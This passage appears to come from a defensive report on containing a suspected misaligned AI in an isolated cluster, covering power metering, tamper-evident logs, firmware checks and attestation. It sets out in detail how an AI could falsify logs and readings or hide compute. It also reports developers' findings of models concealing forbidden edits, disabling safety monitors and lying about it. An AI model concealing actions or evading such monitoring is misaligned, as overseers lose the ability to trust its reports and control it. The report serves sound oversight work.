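Some OpenAI researchers told the company that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that people must check closely before building on it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, said all its central ideas came from people. Some said they had developed ideas for its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with the company's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence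 that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

This evidence gives an operator some reason to expect flaws in an isolated AI's long-term plans, but I don't think a night shift should depend on it.

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Repeating one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result, but newer models have come out since. A plan for misleading a technician or hiding a file also doesn't need the originality that a publishable paper does.

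### Writing and testing code

Isolation hampers coding less than most work because an agent can run its program locally and see whether it works. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were also strongest at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, so experts can evidently underestimate agents at this kind of work.

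In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. In the six months before the announcement, people had stepped in to help the intern at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. An isolated AI could get such help only from the staff on site.

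Agents need less help than they used to. In its November report, OpenAI estimated that between March and October the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for those that take four to eight hours. According to Infobae, the company cautioned that part of the gain may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. Success also varied by type of work, and was only 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

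An AI with thousands of agents can make up for a 35 per cent success rate by having several agents try the same task. If a project needed five such tasks in a row, and the AI made one attempt at each, it would finish about one time in 200. If ten agents tried each task and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.65¹⁰, or nearly 99 per cent, and all five tasks would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

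That calculation relies on two generous assumptions. The first is that the AI can tell which attempt succeeded, which is easy for a program that can be tested but hard for a strategy. The second is that the failures are unrelated. Kirgis and colleagues' agents made the same kinds of mistake on different questions and with different models, so ten more attempts might have produced ten more rejected papers. A large share of the cluster is therefore most useful to the AI for work it can check by itself inside the building.

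### Training on local data

An isolated AI could also use the chips to train itself or another model. Training does not need the internet if the data is already in storage. In October, OpenAI decided to train its most advanced models on saved web pages, which shows that a leading company considers offline training practical.

As a rule of thumb, training a model takes six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of training data. Assume a model with 100 billion weights, and chips that each sustain a quadrillion useful operations a second. In 72 hours, 710 chips could train it on about 300 billion tokens, and the full 71,000 chips on about 30 trillion. Adjusting how an existing model behaves usually takes far fewer than 300 billion tokens. With full control, the AI might have enough computing power to train a large model from scratch, but the chips it used for training could not run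 agents at the same time.

An AI with access to the chips might not be able to use them well. OpenAI's agents succeeded by themselves in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents improved the training of small models, in some cases beyond what human experts had managed. Each experiment had a fixed score, such as training speed, that software could measure. An AI trying to improve its coding could create similar tests inside the cluster, but it would have more trouble measuring whether training had made it better at dealing with people or with systems it could no longer reach.

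The data stored on the cluster also limits what training it can do. A cluster used for developing models may hold large training datasets, old checkpoints and records of agents' earlier work. One that only serves customers may hold little besides the finished model, so the operator should check what is stored before assuming that serious training is possible. Training also tends to leave large new files, because a model must be saved to survive a power cut. Staff can look for these files when they check the stored checkpoints for changes.

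### Old information and missing feedback

After the cut, an AI still has what it learned in training, what is in the cluster's storage and what its agents observed before the links went down. It can keep its information about the servers around it current by examining them, but its information about everything else starts to go out of date.

Some of that knowledge goes out of date quickly. The AI may have a password for an outside account but cannot check whether it still works. It does not know whether a software company has fixed a security flaw, whether other data centres have shut down their copies of the model, or what investigators have found. It may also be unable to reach company documents. Guo and Tomlinson note that the databases AI systems search for such material are usually in the company's ordinary IT systems or in the cloud.

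The operator can make the AI's information go out of date faster. While the cluster is isolated, staff elsewhere can change every password and key the AI ever held, close the accounts its agents used, and repair the outside systems those agents had visited. A plan that depends on any of these will fail at its first step. Staff should not record the changes on the cluster or discuss them where its microphones or cameras could pick them up.

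The AI would also lack feedback from outside the cluster. It could build a model of an outside network and rehearse against it, but the model would contain the AI's own mistakes and outdated assumptions. It could prepare several versions of a plan in case one failed, or thousands with enough agents, but it could not learn which fit the real network until a link returned.

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had outside feedback but used it badly, so losing it might hamper today's agents less than it would a good human planner. Isolation also does little harm to plans that rely on slow-changing facts, such as that common software will have much the same design next week and that people will still be impatient to get their service back. The AI can also learn about the outside by observing what the staff on site type, what they ask and which machines they examine first.

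### How activity shows

Computing uses electricity and gives off heat, and both are hard to hide from instruments outside the cluster. Staff can compare their readings with the jobs that are supposed to be running.

The comparison works best after a freeze, when every job has stopped and the power should fall to a steady idle level. On a busy cluster, a hidden job may not raise the total power at all, because it can take chips from a declared job, which then runs more slowly. Suppose idle chips draw 15 per cent of their full power, so the illustrative cluster uses about 15 MW after the freeze. If the AI puts one per cent of the chips back to work, the total rises by about 0.85 MW, or nearly 6 per cent. A good meter on the supply should show that clearly if staff already know the normal idle level, which they can measure during routine maintenance.

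Isolation alone should also reduce the power use of a cluster that mostly answers customers' requests, as it probably did at Facebook's data centres. If power use stays high after the requests stop, something else is using the chips. This test doesn't work on a cluster that was training a model, because training needs no customers and may continue at full power.

The cooling system provides a second measurement of power use. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and one megawatt warms about 24 litres of water a second by 10°C. Staff can use the cooling water's flow rate and its temperature on the way in and out to calculate how much heat the servers are producing. This measurement lags behind changes in power use, but a large disagreement with the electricity meter means one of the two is wrong.

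Each server's BMC also reports power, temperature and fan speed, according to Guo and Tomlinson. These readings are more detailed than those from a meter at the site entrance, and staff can use them to identify a particular rack. But the readings travel over the management network, so an AI that controlled it could falsify them. Staff can check them against a portable meter clamped around the rack's power cable.

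The job scheduler's records should then explain the readings. They show which job had which servers, who started it and when. Several kinds of mismatch deserve attention:

- servers that the scheduler lists as free are drawing as much power as busy ones;
- a job described as a small test is using hundreds of chips;
- a job has ended, but the servers it used have not cooled down;
- the switches between racks are carrying the bursts of traffic typical of large training runs, although nobody has declared one.

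All of these mismatches can have innocent explanations. Hardware fails every day, so the recovery software often moves and restarts jobs, and the records may lag behind. Staff should learn how many mismatches are normal before they need to interpret one in an emergency.

Power readings are much worse at revealing a small job. One copy of the model on eight chips would add about 10 kW to the idle cluster's 15 MW, which is less than 0.1% and probably wouldn't show on a site meter. By the estimate above, that copy could still run 100 agents, which is plenty for planning. A meter on each rack might detect it if the rack were otherwise idle. If staff cannot meter every rack, they have to cut the power to the chips to be sure no such copy is running.

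## Keeping a trustworthy record of what the cluster does

A careful company copies its cluster's logs to off-site storage as the machines write them. Cutting the network stops this copying. After that, the only record of new logins, jobs, firmware updates and agents' actions is on machines that the AI may control.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) addresses almost the same problem, with a machine that has to keep a log, might fall under an attacker's control, and only occasionally contacts a trusted computer. Schneier and Kelsey point out that a fast, secure and permanent connection would solve the problem, because the machine could send each entry away as soon as it wrote it. An operator who isolates a cluster gives up that connection. Staff should therefore immediately lock the off-site copy of the log against changes and note its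 last entry, because that copy is the best record they will have of the time before the cut.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, which works as a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a fingerprint under a modern function such as SHA-256.

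In a hash chain, the logging software makes each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

h(n) = H(h(n−1), entry n)

H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value such as a row of zeros. The table shows a log of three entries, with invented four-character fingerprints. In the last column, an intruder has rewritten entry 2 to hide the new administrator and then recalculated the chain.

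| n | Entry | Original h(n) | h(n) after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 job 318 starts on rack 7 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:05 account "backup7" gains administrator rights | b40d | e6a3 |
| 3 | 14:09 job 318 ends | 29f8 | 51d7 |

The text of entry 3 is the same in both versions, but its fingerprint changes because the fingerprint before it has changed. If the intruder had edited entry 2 without recalculating, anyone who checked the chain would have found the fault. After the recalculation, the chain is internally consistent, and the only evidence of the edit is a copy of 29f8 that the intruder could not reach. A hash chain kept entirely inside the cluster therefore gives little protection against an AI that controls the logging machine. But a single fingerprint stored outside the cluster can be used to detect changes to any earlier entry, even if there are millions.

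An outside fingerprint lets staff show that nobody has changed, removed or inserted anything among the entries it covers since they received the fingerprint, but not that those entries were true. For example, an intact chain can contain the entry "Job 318 ends" while job 318 is still running. Schneier and Kelsey write that once an attacker controls the machine, it will log whatever the attacker wants, and no security measure can protect those entries.

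The end of the log is also exposed. If the last fingerprint saved outside the cluster is b40d, an intruder can delete entry 3 and everything that remains will still match. The longer staff wait between saving fingerprints outside, the more of the record an AI could rewrite. Schneier and Kelsey write that a system's designer can adjust this interval, and that the machine should report more often if the designer expects more frequent compromises. On a cluster with a suspect AI, the interval should be a few minutes.

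Without a network, a technician can still read a SHA-256 fingerprint, which is 64 characters long, over the telephone to a colleague elsewhere, who writes it down. Schneier and Kelsey proposed something similar for starting a log on a machine with only a voice line, using a fingerprint cut to 20 digits. They also suggested sending diskettes by courier.

### Forward-secure logging

Schneier and Kelsey's own scheme also protects entries written since the last outside fingerprint, as long as the AI did not yet control the machine that wrote them. Before the log starts, that machine and a trusted computer elsewhere share a secret key, A(1). For each entry, the machine uses the current key to calculate a tag that nobody can produce without the key. It then hashes the key to make the next one and erases the old one:

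tag(n) = MAC(A(n), h(n))

A(n+1) = H(A(n))

MAC stands for message authentication code, the function that produces the tag. Hashing works in only one direction, so anyone who has A(4) can calculate A(5) but not A(3).

Suppose the AI takes over just after the machine has finished with entry 3. The AI finds A(4) in memory. To rewrite entry 2, it would need new tags for entries 2 and 3, but the keys for those tags no longer exist on the cluster. It could delete entry 3, but it could not write a replacement or continue the log from entry 2. The trusted computer can calculate every key from A(1), so it will find the gap. A log that stops early will not pass as complete, because the scheme requires a formal closing entry.

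The machine also encrypts each entry with a key it derives from A(n). An AI that takes over later therefore cannot read the earlier entries or use them to find out how much investigators know.

Bellare and Yee (2001; first version 1998) gave this idea a firmer mathematical basis in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*. They define forward security for systems that rely on shared keys and prove that their constructions achieve it. The constructions use a generator that produces a series of keys and whose current state does not reveal its earlier output. Bellare and Yee build the tags and the encryption from this generator, then apply the tags to access logs that have to survive a break-in.

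Kelsey later warned, in an email that Travis H. quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". This condition is harder to meet on an AI cluster than in the cases he and Schneier discussed, such as electronic wallets and digital cameras. When an outside attacker breaks in, the entries written before the break-in are still sound. But a suspect AI may have held valid credentials for months, so it may be unclear where the trustworthy part of the log ends.

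If the AI takes over after the machine has written an entry but before it has replaced the key, the AI can forge that entry. It may also be able to alter events still waiting in a queue for their tags. Staff learn of any tampering only when they bring the log to the trusted computer. They must also set up the scheme before an emergency, because an AI already on the machine when the machine creates the first key can copy that key.

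Machines in the cluster can also keep evidence of what one another's logs contained. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that each machine regularly record other machines' latest fingerprints in its own log, so that a forger has to alter several logs at once. If the AI controls 100 of 1,000 servers, and each server sends its fingerprints to five others that staff picked at random beforehand, the chance that the AI controls all five of a given server's partners is about one in 100,000. Staff have to pick the partners because the AI would choose other servers it controls. The method still works after isolation because the internal networks stay up, but it is of little use if the AI controls most of the machines.

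### Putting the record out of reach

All these methods reveal tampering but don't prevent it. Schneier and Kelsey say that preventing the deletion of entries requires hardware that can write but not erase, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. They cite the astronomer Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. The table compares write-once storage with two ways of keeping a record outside the cluster.

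| Remedy | What it protects | What it misses | What staff must prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage on site | Entries already written, even if the AI later gains administrator rights | False entries, and any that arrive once the disks are full | Blank disks, and a locked room for the full ones |
| One-way link to an outside recorder | Entries already sent, which staff elsewhere can read at once | False entries, and any the AI never sends | The link, a recorder with no other connections, and someone to watch it |
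| Meters on power and cooling | Physical measurements that never pass through the cluster | Which programs ran, and most small jobs | Separate meters and wiring, and normal readings from drills |

Some storage systems are "write-once" only because software blocks anyone from deleting files before a certain date. These systems are better than ordinary disks, but an AI with high enough privileges might change the date or erase the whole system. A disk whose surface physically cannot be rewritten does not have this weakness.

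A one-way link restores some of the off-site logging that isolation cut. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2021) lists one-way links, or data diodes, among the common equipment for moving data between networks of different sensitivity. One use it gives for such equipment is feeding a central audit or monitoring system from several of these networks. SERDP-ESTCP, the US defence department's environmental and energy research programmes, considered diodes for sending energy data out of its buildings. Someone often had to travel to collect the data on hard drives, which cost thousands of dollars, and the data could be six months old by then. A diode could send data continuously for less than the cost of one trip, but some data-intensive projects might exceed its capacity, and it would not suit a system that needs a two-way connection.

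Because nothing can come back through a diode, the cluster never receives confirmation that an entry arrived. If the entries form a hash chain, the recorder can at least detect a missing one. The logging software should also send a short entry every few seconds when nothing is happening, so staff notice quickly if the stream stops.

A diode that carries logs out of the building can also carry out other data, including the model. The recorder should therefore have no connection to any other network, and the link should be slow. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Sending it would take under three minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but more than 18 days at 1 megabit a second.

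At four bytes per token, agents on the illustrative 100 MW cluster would produce about 1.4 gigabits of text a second, over a thousand times what the slower link could carry. Staff can instead keep the full transcripts on write-once disks inside the cluster and send out only the management logs and the transcripts' fingerprints. Once staff freeze the jobs, there should be few new transcripts to record.

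People should also read the recorder's contents with some caution, because an AI that controls the logging machine can write any text into an entry, including instructions to another AI that helps staff search the logs.

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the US research institute RAND, proposes building whole facilities around data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. The facilities are designed to run finished models while protecting them from the most capable foreign states. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and relies on mathematical proofs that the rules for passing data between them are sound. RAND says that operators could build such centres now with proven technology, and recommends starting detailed designs and prototypes.

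It also lists the restrictions that make the design unsuitable for general use: limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software would make an unauthorised change easier to spot, but developers training a new model change their code constantly. The design mainly defends against outsiders who want to steal or manipulate a model. It would help against a misaligned model inside the facility only where the model needed a path that the diodes block.

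Another proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), would let an outsider record a cluster's traffic without trusting the cluster's owner. Passive splitters in the optical fibres divert part of the light to a recorder. A splitter has no processor or software for an AI to reprogram, and the design needs no processor that both the owner and the outsider trust. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a modest sum for parts. An isolated cluster has no outside traffic to record, so an operator might get more use from splitters on the internal links to storage and the management servers. Encryption would hide the content of that traffic, leaving mainly its timing and volume.

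### False readings at Natanz

Operators of at least one isolated plant are known to have seen false readings during an attack. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm built to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, and the worm probably arrived on a removable drive. It interfered with the controllers of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems specialist, and others analyzed the worm's code and found that it could record readings from normal operation and play them back to the control room during an attack.

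In early 2010, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency noticed that Iran's Natanz enrichment plant was replacing centrifuges at an unusual rate. It is still uncertain how many of those centrifuges Stuxnet broke, but the inspectors could count the machines leaving the hall without relying on data from the controllers.

Stuxnet's developers, widely thought to have been working for the United States and Israel, studied their target in detail and wrote the deception in advance. An AI would have to work out its own deception on the cluster, perhaps without knowing which instruments staff were watching. Unlike Stuxnet, it could change its approach when staff became suspicious.

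The operators at Natanz needed a measurement that did not pass through the compromised controllers. Power and cooling meters can provide one for an AI cluster, but only if they share no network with it. Many ordinary meters do share one. The power strips in a rack may report over the management network, and the cooling system may send its readings to a server that cluster administrators can log into. Guo and Tomlinson leave power and cooling controls out of their draft, so an operator who follows it still has to trace these connections. The safest meter has its own sensor and display, and a person writes down its readings.

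### What developers have seen models conceal

AI developers have reported that some models hid what they did, mostly in small ways while working on assigned tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (April 2026) reports that early versions of the model took actions they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal them, in fewer than 0.001 per cent of interactions during internal testing. In one case, the model had obtained an exact answer by a prohibited method and reasoned that its submission should not look too accurate. In another, it edited files without permission and kept the edits out of the change history.

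Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during these episodes and found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where the model's written reasoning was ambiguous. It found no clear cover-ups by the final version. Its automated monitoring of coding sessions had found clear cases at a rate below one in a million, but it warned that the rate could be higher where the chance to cover something up is more obvious. An isolated cluster with altered logs and worried investigators would be such a setting.

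Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers monitoring of the model's use inside the company. In fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. According to Anthropic, the model was trying to finish users' tasks, not pursuing aims of its own. The monitoring found no evasion of oversight.

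OpenAI has disclosed similar behaviour outside its system cards. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol often added instructions for its later versions on how to hide mistakes or odd behaviour from testers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. The article gives no rate.

Two incidents in October 2026 bear more directly on logging. OpenAI had told an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol not to send messages in the workplace chat app. The agent took this as permission to switch off safety alerts meant for the security team, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI also found several cases where agents started software with monitoring switched off.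 The company does not know whether the models were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring.

None of these companies reports a model falsifying a whole cluster's records. The percentages are little help in estimating how likely that is, because they come from ordinary work, mostly by models that the developer had no particular reason to suspect, and they count only detected concealment. Even so, a rate just under 0.001 per cent could mean almost 100 cases a day on a cluster that handles ten million interactions daily. The October incidents give operators a more practical reason for caution. An agent can remove a monitor during a routine coding job, perhaps without any hostile aim, and the record is then as incomplete as if the aim had been hostile.

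### Comparing two independent records

Operators cannot make any single record fully trustworthy, but they can compare two records when no single system could have altered both. They can find such a pair by tracing each record back to its sensor and listing every machine, account and person along the way. If anything appears on both lists, the records are not independent. The lists should include clocks, because an AI that controls the cluster's time server could shift the times in two otherwise separate logs.

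After a freeze, one good pair of records is the job log on the outside recorder and a handwritten sheet of readings from a separate electricity meter.

Suppose staff have frozen every job on a row of 20 racks with 72 chips each. At the idle rate assumed for the illustrative cluster, the row should draw about 300 kW. In drills, the reading always stayed within 10 kW of that figure. At 17:30 the log still shows no jobs, but the meter reads 360 kW. The extra 60 kW could power about 50 busy chips, enough for six copies of the model, which could run some 600 agents. To hide the extra draw, the AI would have to alter a meter it has no connection to or persuade the technician to write down a different number.

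Staff should set the permitted difference before an emergency and write it next to the meter. If a reading falls outside it, they should repeat the measurement once with a second portable meter, which takes a few minutes. If the mismatch remains, they should cut the power to the chips without first looking for an explanation in the cluster's own logs, since those logs may be false. Staff can look for the cause while the chips are off, working on clean machines with the write-once disks and the outside recorder. The cause might turn out to be a faulty fan or an unlogged job, in which case the owner will have lost some hours of work.

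## Checking firmware and stored data for changes

Once the AI chips are off, staff have to find out what the AI changed while it had power. They should check the firmware before the stored data, because altered firmware in the machines that read the data could hide changes to it. For example, a drive with altered firmware could return the original version of a file during an inspection and a different version afterwards.

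### Where an AI server keeps its firmware

Besides its main processor, a server contains many small processors that run their own firmware. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) puts the number at tens or even hundreds in some systems. The table lists the parts that matter most in an AI cluster.

| Part | What its firmware does | What an unauthorised change could affect |
|---|---|---|
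| BMC | Runs the small computer that restarts, monitors and updates the server | Later restarts and firmware updates, and the readings staff receive |
| Start-up firmware (UEFI, formerly BIOS) | Prepares the hardware and loads the operating system | Everything that loads after it |
| Network card | Moves data between the server and the network | Traffic through the card, and any start-up code the card supplies to the main processor |
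| Drives and storage controllers | Write data and read it back | The files the server receives |
| AI chips | Start the chip and manage its operation | The chip's work, and possibly the rest of the server |

Power supplies and fans may have firmware too.

Reinstalling an operating system rewrites only the disk that holds it. Firmware is stored in separate memory that keeps its contents when the power goes off, according to NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018). The security researcher HD Moore says in his talk *Lights Out* (2026) that a BMC also keeps its settings and user accounts in this memory. If an AI had created an account for itself on a BMC, that account would still work after staff wiped the server and replaced its disks.

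Start-up firmware is a partial exception. Guo and Tomlinson write that malicious start-up code can sit either in a small section of the disk or in a memory chip on the main board. Replacing the disk removes only the code stored on it. They also write that these attacks become feasible once an intruder has full access to a server or has compromised its BMC. An AI confined to an ordinary program would first have to gain that access, so staff should start by checking the machines where it might have had administrator rights.

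### A firmware implant that faked its own removal

On 28 December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported malware, which it named iLOBleed, in the firmware of the iLO 4, a BMC in servers from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*, attackers had used the malware to wipe the servers of Iranian organisations. SecurityWeek reported that iLOBleed first appeared in 2020 and that nobody had established who was behind it. The attackers could use an old flaw, for which HPE (2022) said it had released a fix in 2017.

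The usual remedy for bad firmware is to install a new version. Hulshof reports in *DIVD-2021-00039*, a case file from the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, that the iLOBleed malware blocked the update and displayed a fake upgrade on the BMC's web page. An administrator would have seen a successful upgrade while the malware stayed in place. The attackers had failed to copy the page's newest design, so someone who knew that design might have noticed the fake. The version a BMC reports is therefore poor evidence of what it is running.

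Newer servers are better protected. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* notes that the affected models had no hardware root of trust, a protected component that checks the BMC's firmware before it runs. HPE's next generation had one, and Eclypsium considered it exposed only if an attacker could install an older, vulnerable firmware version. HPE said the newer iLO 5 was not affected.

However, in June 2025 CISA added a flaw in another company's BMC firmware to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. In 2026, Moore's team analysed 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, using AI models for much of the work, and reported 123 confirmed findings. An operator with recent servers can expect unauthorised changes to be harder to make and easier to detect than in 2021, but should still check for them.

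### Protection, detection and recovery

Regenscheid's guidelines are a draft of NIST's SP 800-193, the final version of which NIST published in May 2018. They rest on three principles: protecting firmware from unauthorised changes, detecting the changes that get through, and recovering from them. Newer work builds on the guidelines, including OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of an open specification for such protections.

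A device should accept a firmware update only if it carries a valid digital signature, usually the manufacturer's. Regenscheid distinguishes this signature from permission to install the update, which normally comes from the owner. A stolen administrator password might supply the permission, but it would not produce a valid signature for altered firmware. Someone with the password might still be able to install a genuine older version with known flaws, so some devices check version numbers and let only a person at the machine go back to an earlier one.

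Signatures also do not protect every stored setting that firmware relies on, such as which disk to start from and which outside code to allow. Regenscheid warns that an intruder might change these settings through the normal controls, leaving values that are valid but wrong. Staff therefore need both the correct firmware and a saved list of the correct settings.

To recover, a device needs a good copy of its firmware, which it may keep in a second memory chip or download. Regenscheid recommends supporting both methods. A device that can only download its firmware can't do so on an isolated cluster, so the operator should keep firmware files for every server model at another site for somebody to carry in.

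Some recovery methods require proof that a person is present, such as pressing a button or moving a small connector on the main board. Regenscheid doesn't accept remote consoles, or anything else malware could imitate, as proof. Requiring a person makes recovery slow on thousands of servers, but it keeps one route to the firmware that no program on the cluster can use.

Automatic recovery may overwrite the altered firmware before investigators have copied it. It may also restore the version that the intruder exploited, which Regenscheid warns can lead to a cycle of attack and recovery. Staff should copy suspect firmware first, then install a version that fixes the flaw, if one exists.

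### Measured start-up and attestation

In a measured start-up, a server records a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it. Attestation is a signed report of those fingerprints that a separate machine can check. Many servers do this with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and the fingerprints.

1. When the server starts, a register in the TPM holds a fixed value, such as a row of zeros.
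2. The first piece of code calculates the fingerprint of the next piece and sends it to the TPM as a measurement.
3. The TPM combines the measurement with the value already in the register: new value = H(old value, measurement). H is a hash function, as in the log chains described earlier.
4. The next piece of code runs and measures its successor in the same way, until the operating system has loaded.
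5. A checking machine sends the TPM a random number. The TPM signs that number and the register's final value with a key that never leaves the chip.
6. The checking machine verifies the signature and compares the final value with the one that a known good server produces.

The random number prevents an intruder from answering with an old report. Software on the server can add measurements to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice or reset it without a restart.

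In this example, with invented four-character fingerprints, somebody has changed the start-up code on a network card.

| Stage | Expected measurement | Reported measurement | Expected register | Reported register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power on | none | none | 0000 | 0000 |
| Start-up firmware | 3fa2 | 3fa2 | 91c7 | 91c7 |
| Network card's start-up code | c40b | 7e19 | 5d38 | a6f0 |
| Operating system loader | 08dd | 08dd | e271 | 1b94 |

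The checking machine receives 1b94 instead of the expected e271, which shows that something differs. To identify the difference, it also requests the list of individual measurements from the server. If running that list through the formula gives 1b94, the list matches what the TPM recorded, and staff can see from it that the network card is the cause. The altered code cannot remove its own measurement because the start-up firmware sent that measurement to the TPM before the code ran.

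Secured start-up refuses to run code that fails a signature check, whereas measured start-up lets the code run and records it. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* also draws this distinction. An operator would want both kinds of start-up.

The report describes the server's last start-up. If that was a month ago, it won't show later changes to firmware that loads only at start-up. To get a new report, staff should first copy any working memory they need, then restart the servers in small groups, with no jobs waiting to run.

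### What attestation can miss

Some devices don't report on their firmware at all. Regenscheid notes that a device may be unable to check its own firmware and may depend on another device to do so. Without that arrangement, a server can pass attestation while one of its drives or power supplies runs altered firmware. Guo and Tomlinson write that the hardware, firmware and drivers around AI chips often lack sufficient monitoring. Before an emergency, the operator should ask the manufacturer which parts each report covers.

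The first code to run is another gap in these checks, because nothing has measured it. Regenscheid writes that misbehaviour in a root of trust cannot be detected, so manufacturers usually put such code in memory that nobody can rewrite or allow only verified changes to it.

Firmware with a valid signature can still have a serious flaw. A matching measurement shows that the server loaded the expected version, but an intruder may have exploited a flaw in that version after it started. Restarting the server erases changes that exist only in working memory, but an intruder that still controls another part of the cluster may be able to make them again if the flaw remains.

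The checking machine is the easiest part to get wrong. An AI that controlled it could replace the list of expected values or make every server appear to pass. Staff should bring in a machine that has never been connected to the cluster, along with expected values from another site. They also need a list of which TPM key belongs to which server, so that one server's report cannot pass as another's. The reports can travel over the suspect network because altering one would invalidate its signature.

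An operator can prepare for these checks when the servers arrive. NIST's practice guide SP 1800-34 demonstrates how to verify that a computer's parts and firmware are genuine and have not changed unexpectedly in manufacturing, delivery or use. An operator that takes measurements on delivery can compare later ones against them. If it first takes them after the alarm, it may record altered firmware as normal.

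### Verifying, rewriting or replacing

Staff can verify the existing firmware, rewrite it from a good copy, or replace the hardware. The table gives estimated costs for the example 100 MW cluster used earlier, which has 71,000 AI chips in about 8,900 servers, at 8 chips per server.

| Method | Cost on the illustrative cluster | Confidence it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Verify by attestation | Hours to days, mostly for restarting servers | Good for the parts that report, none for the others |
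| Rewrite through the BMC | Hours to days | Low if the BMC is suspect, because it may fake the update |
| Rewrite the main board's memory chips by hand | About 22 days for 20 technicians | High for those chips, none for other devices |
| Replace the AI chips | About $2.1 billion, plus any wait for delivery | High for the AI chips, if staff check the new ones |

The third row assumes a technician needs 30 minutes per server and works ten hours a day. The last row assumes $30,000 per AI chip. No plausible change to these assumptions would make replacing a whole cluster a routine precaution.

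New hardware needs checking too. Guo and Tomlinson describe a concentrated and poorly secured supply chain for AI equipment, in which attackers may tamper with parts before delivery. Replacing servers also achieves less if staff reuse the old drives and network cards, because those parts keep their firmware.

Checking a sample of servers by hand can help staff decide what to do. It can reveal widespread tampering, but it cannot show that the whole cluster is unaltered. A technician removes power from each server in the sample, reads its memory chips with a separate device and compares their contents with the manufacturer's version. If the AI has altered one per cent of the servers, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Twenty technicians could check that many in under eight hours. But if the AI has altered only one server,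 the same sample has a 3 per cent chance of including it.

A reasonable plan is to verify the firmware on every server, then rewrite it by hand on any server that fails the check or where the AI probably had administrator rights. Staff should replace parts whose firmware they can neither verify nor rewrite, starting with cheap ones such as network cards. The BMC and the start-up firmware may be able to alter each other, so staff should rewrite both before the server runs again.

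### Comparing stored data with a trusted baseline

Altered data can preserve an AI's influence even after staff replace all the firmware. Some of this data is much easier to replace than to inspect.

| Stored item | What a change could do | Safest treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Alter the model that staff restore | Use a copy that matches an off-site fingerprint |
| Training sets | Influence models that developers train later | Leave out changed and new files until somebody has reviewed them |
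| Software images, the ready-made copies that servers install from | Put altered software on every reinstalled server | Bring clean images from outside |
| Scheduled jobs | Start a program at a set time or after a restart | Delete them all and re-enter only the ones that are needed |
| Credentials | Let a program log in after the clean-up | Cancel and replace them all |
| Backups | Bring altered files back | Use copies that were offline before the AI had access |

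Software images are worth checking early because one altered package can reach thousands of servers. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a software framework for building AI models, in which a malicious component got into the packages PyTorch relied on. Checking credentials is just as urgent, since agents used leftover credentials when OpenAI restarted a compromised test environment in July 2026.

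For the larger stores, staff need a trusted baseline, which is the last state of the software, weights and data for which they have a copy or fingerprint that the AI could not have altered. Its date depends on when the AI may first have gained access, which can be well before the alarm. Suppose the operator sends a list of fingerprints off site every night and isolates the cluster on a Friday. If the suspect agents could write to storage from Monday morning, the baseline is the state recorded in Sunday night's list.

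The list is small enough to carry. A SHA-256 fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, so the fingerprints of a billion files come to 32 gigabytes, plus the files' names. Staff calculate new fingerprints on clean machines and compare them with the list, which sorts the files as follows:

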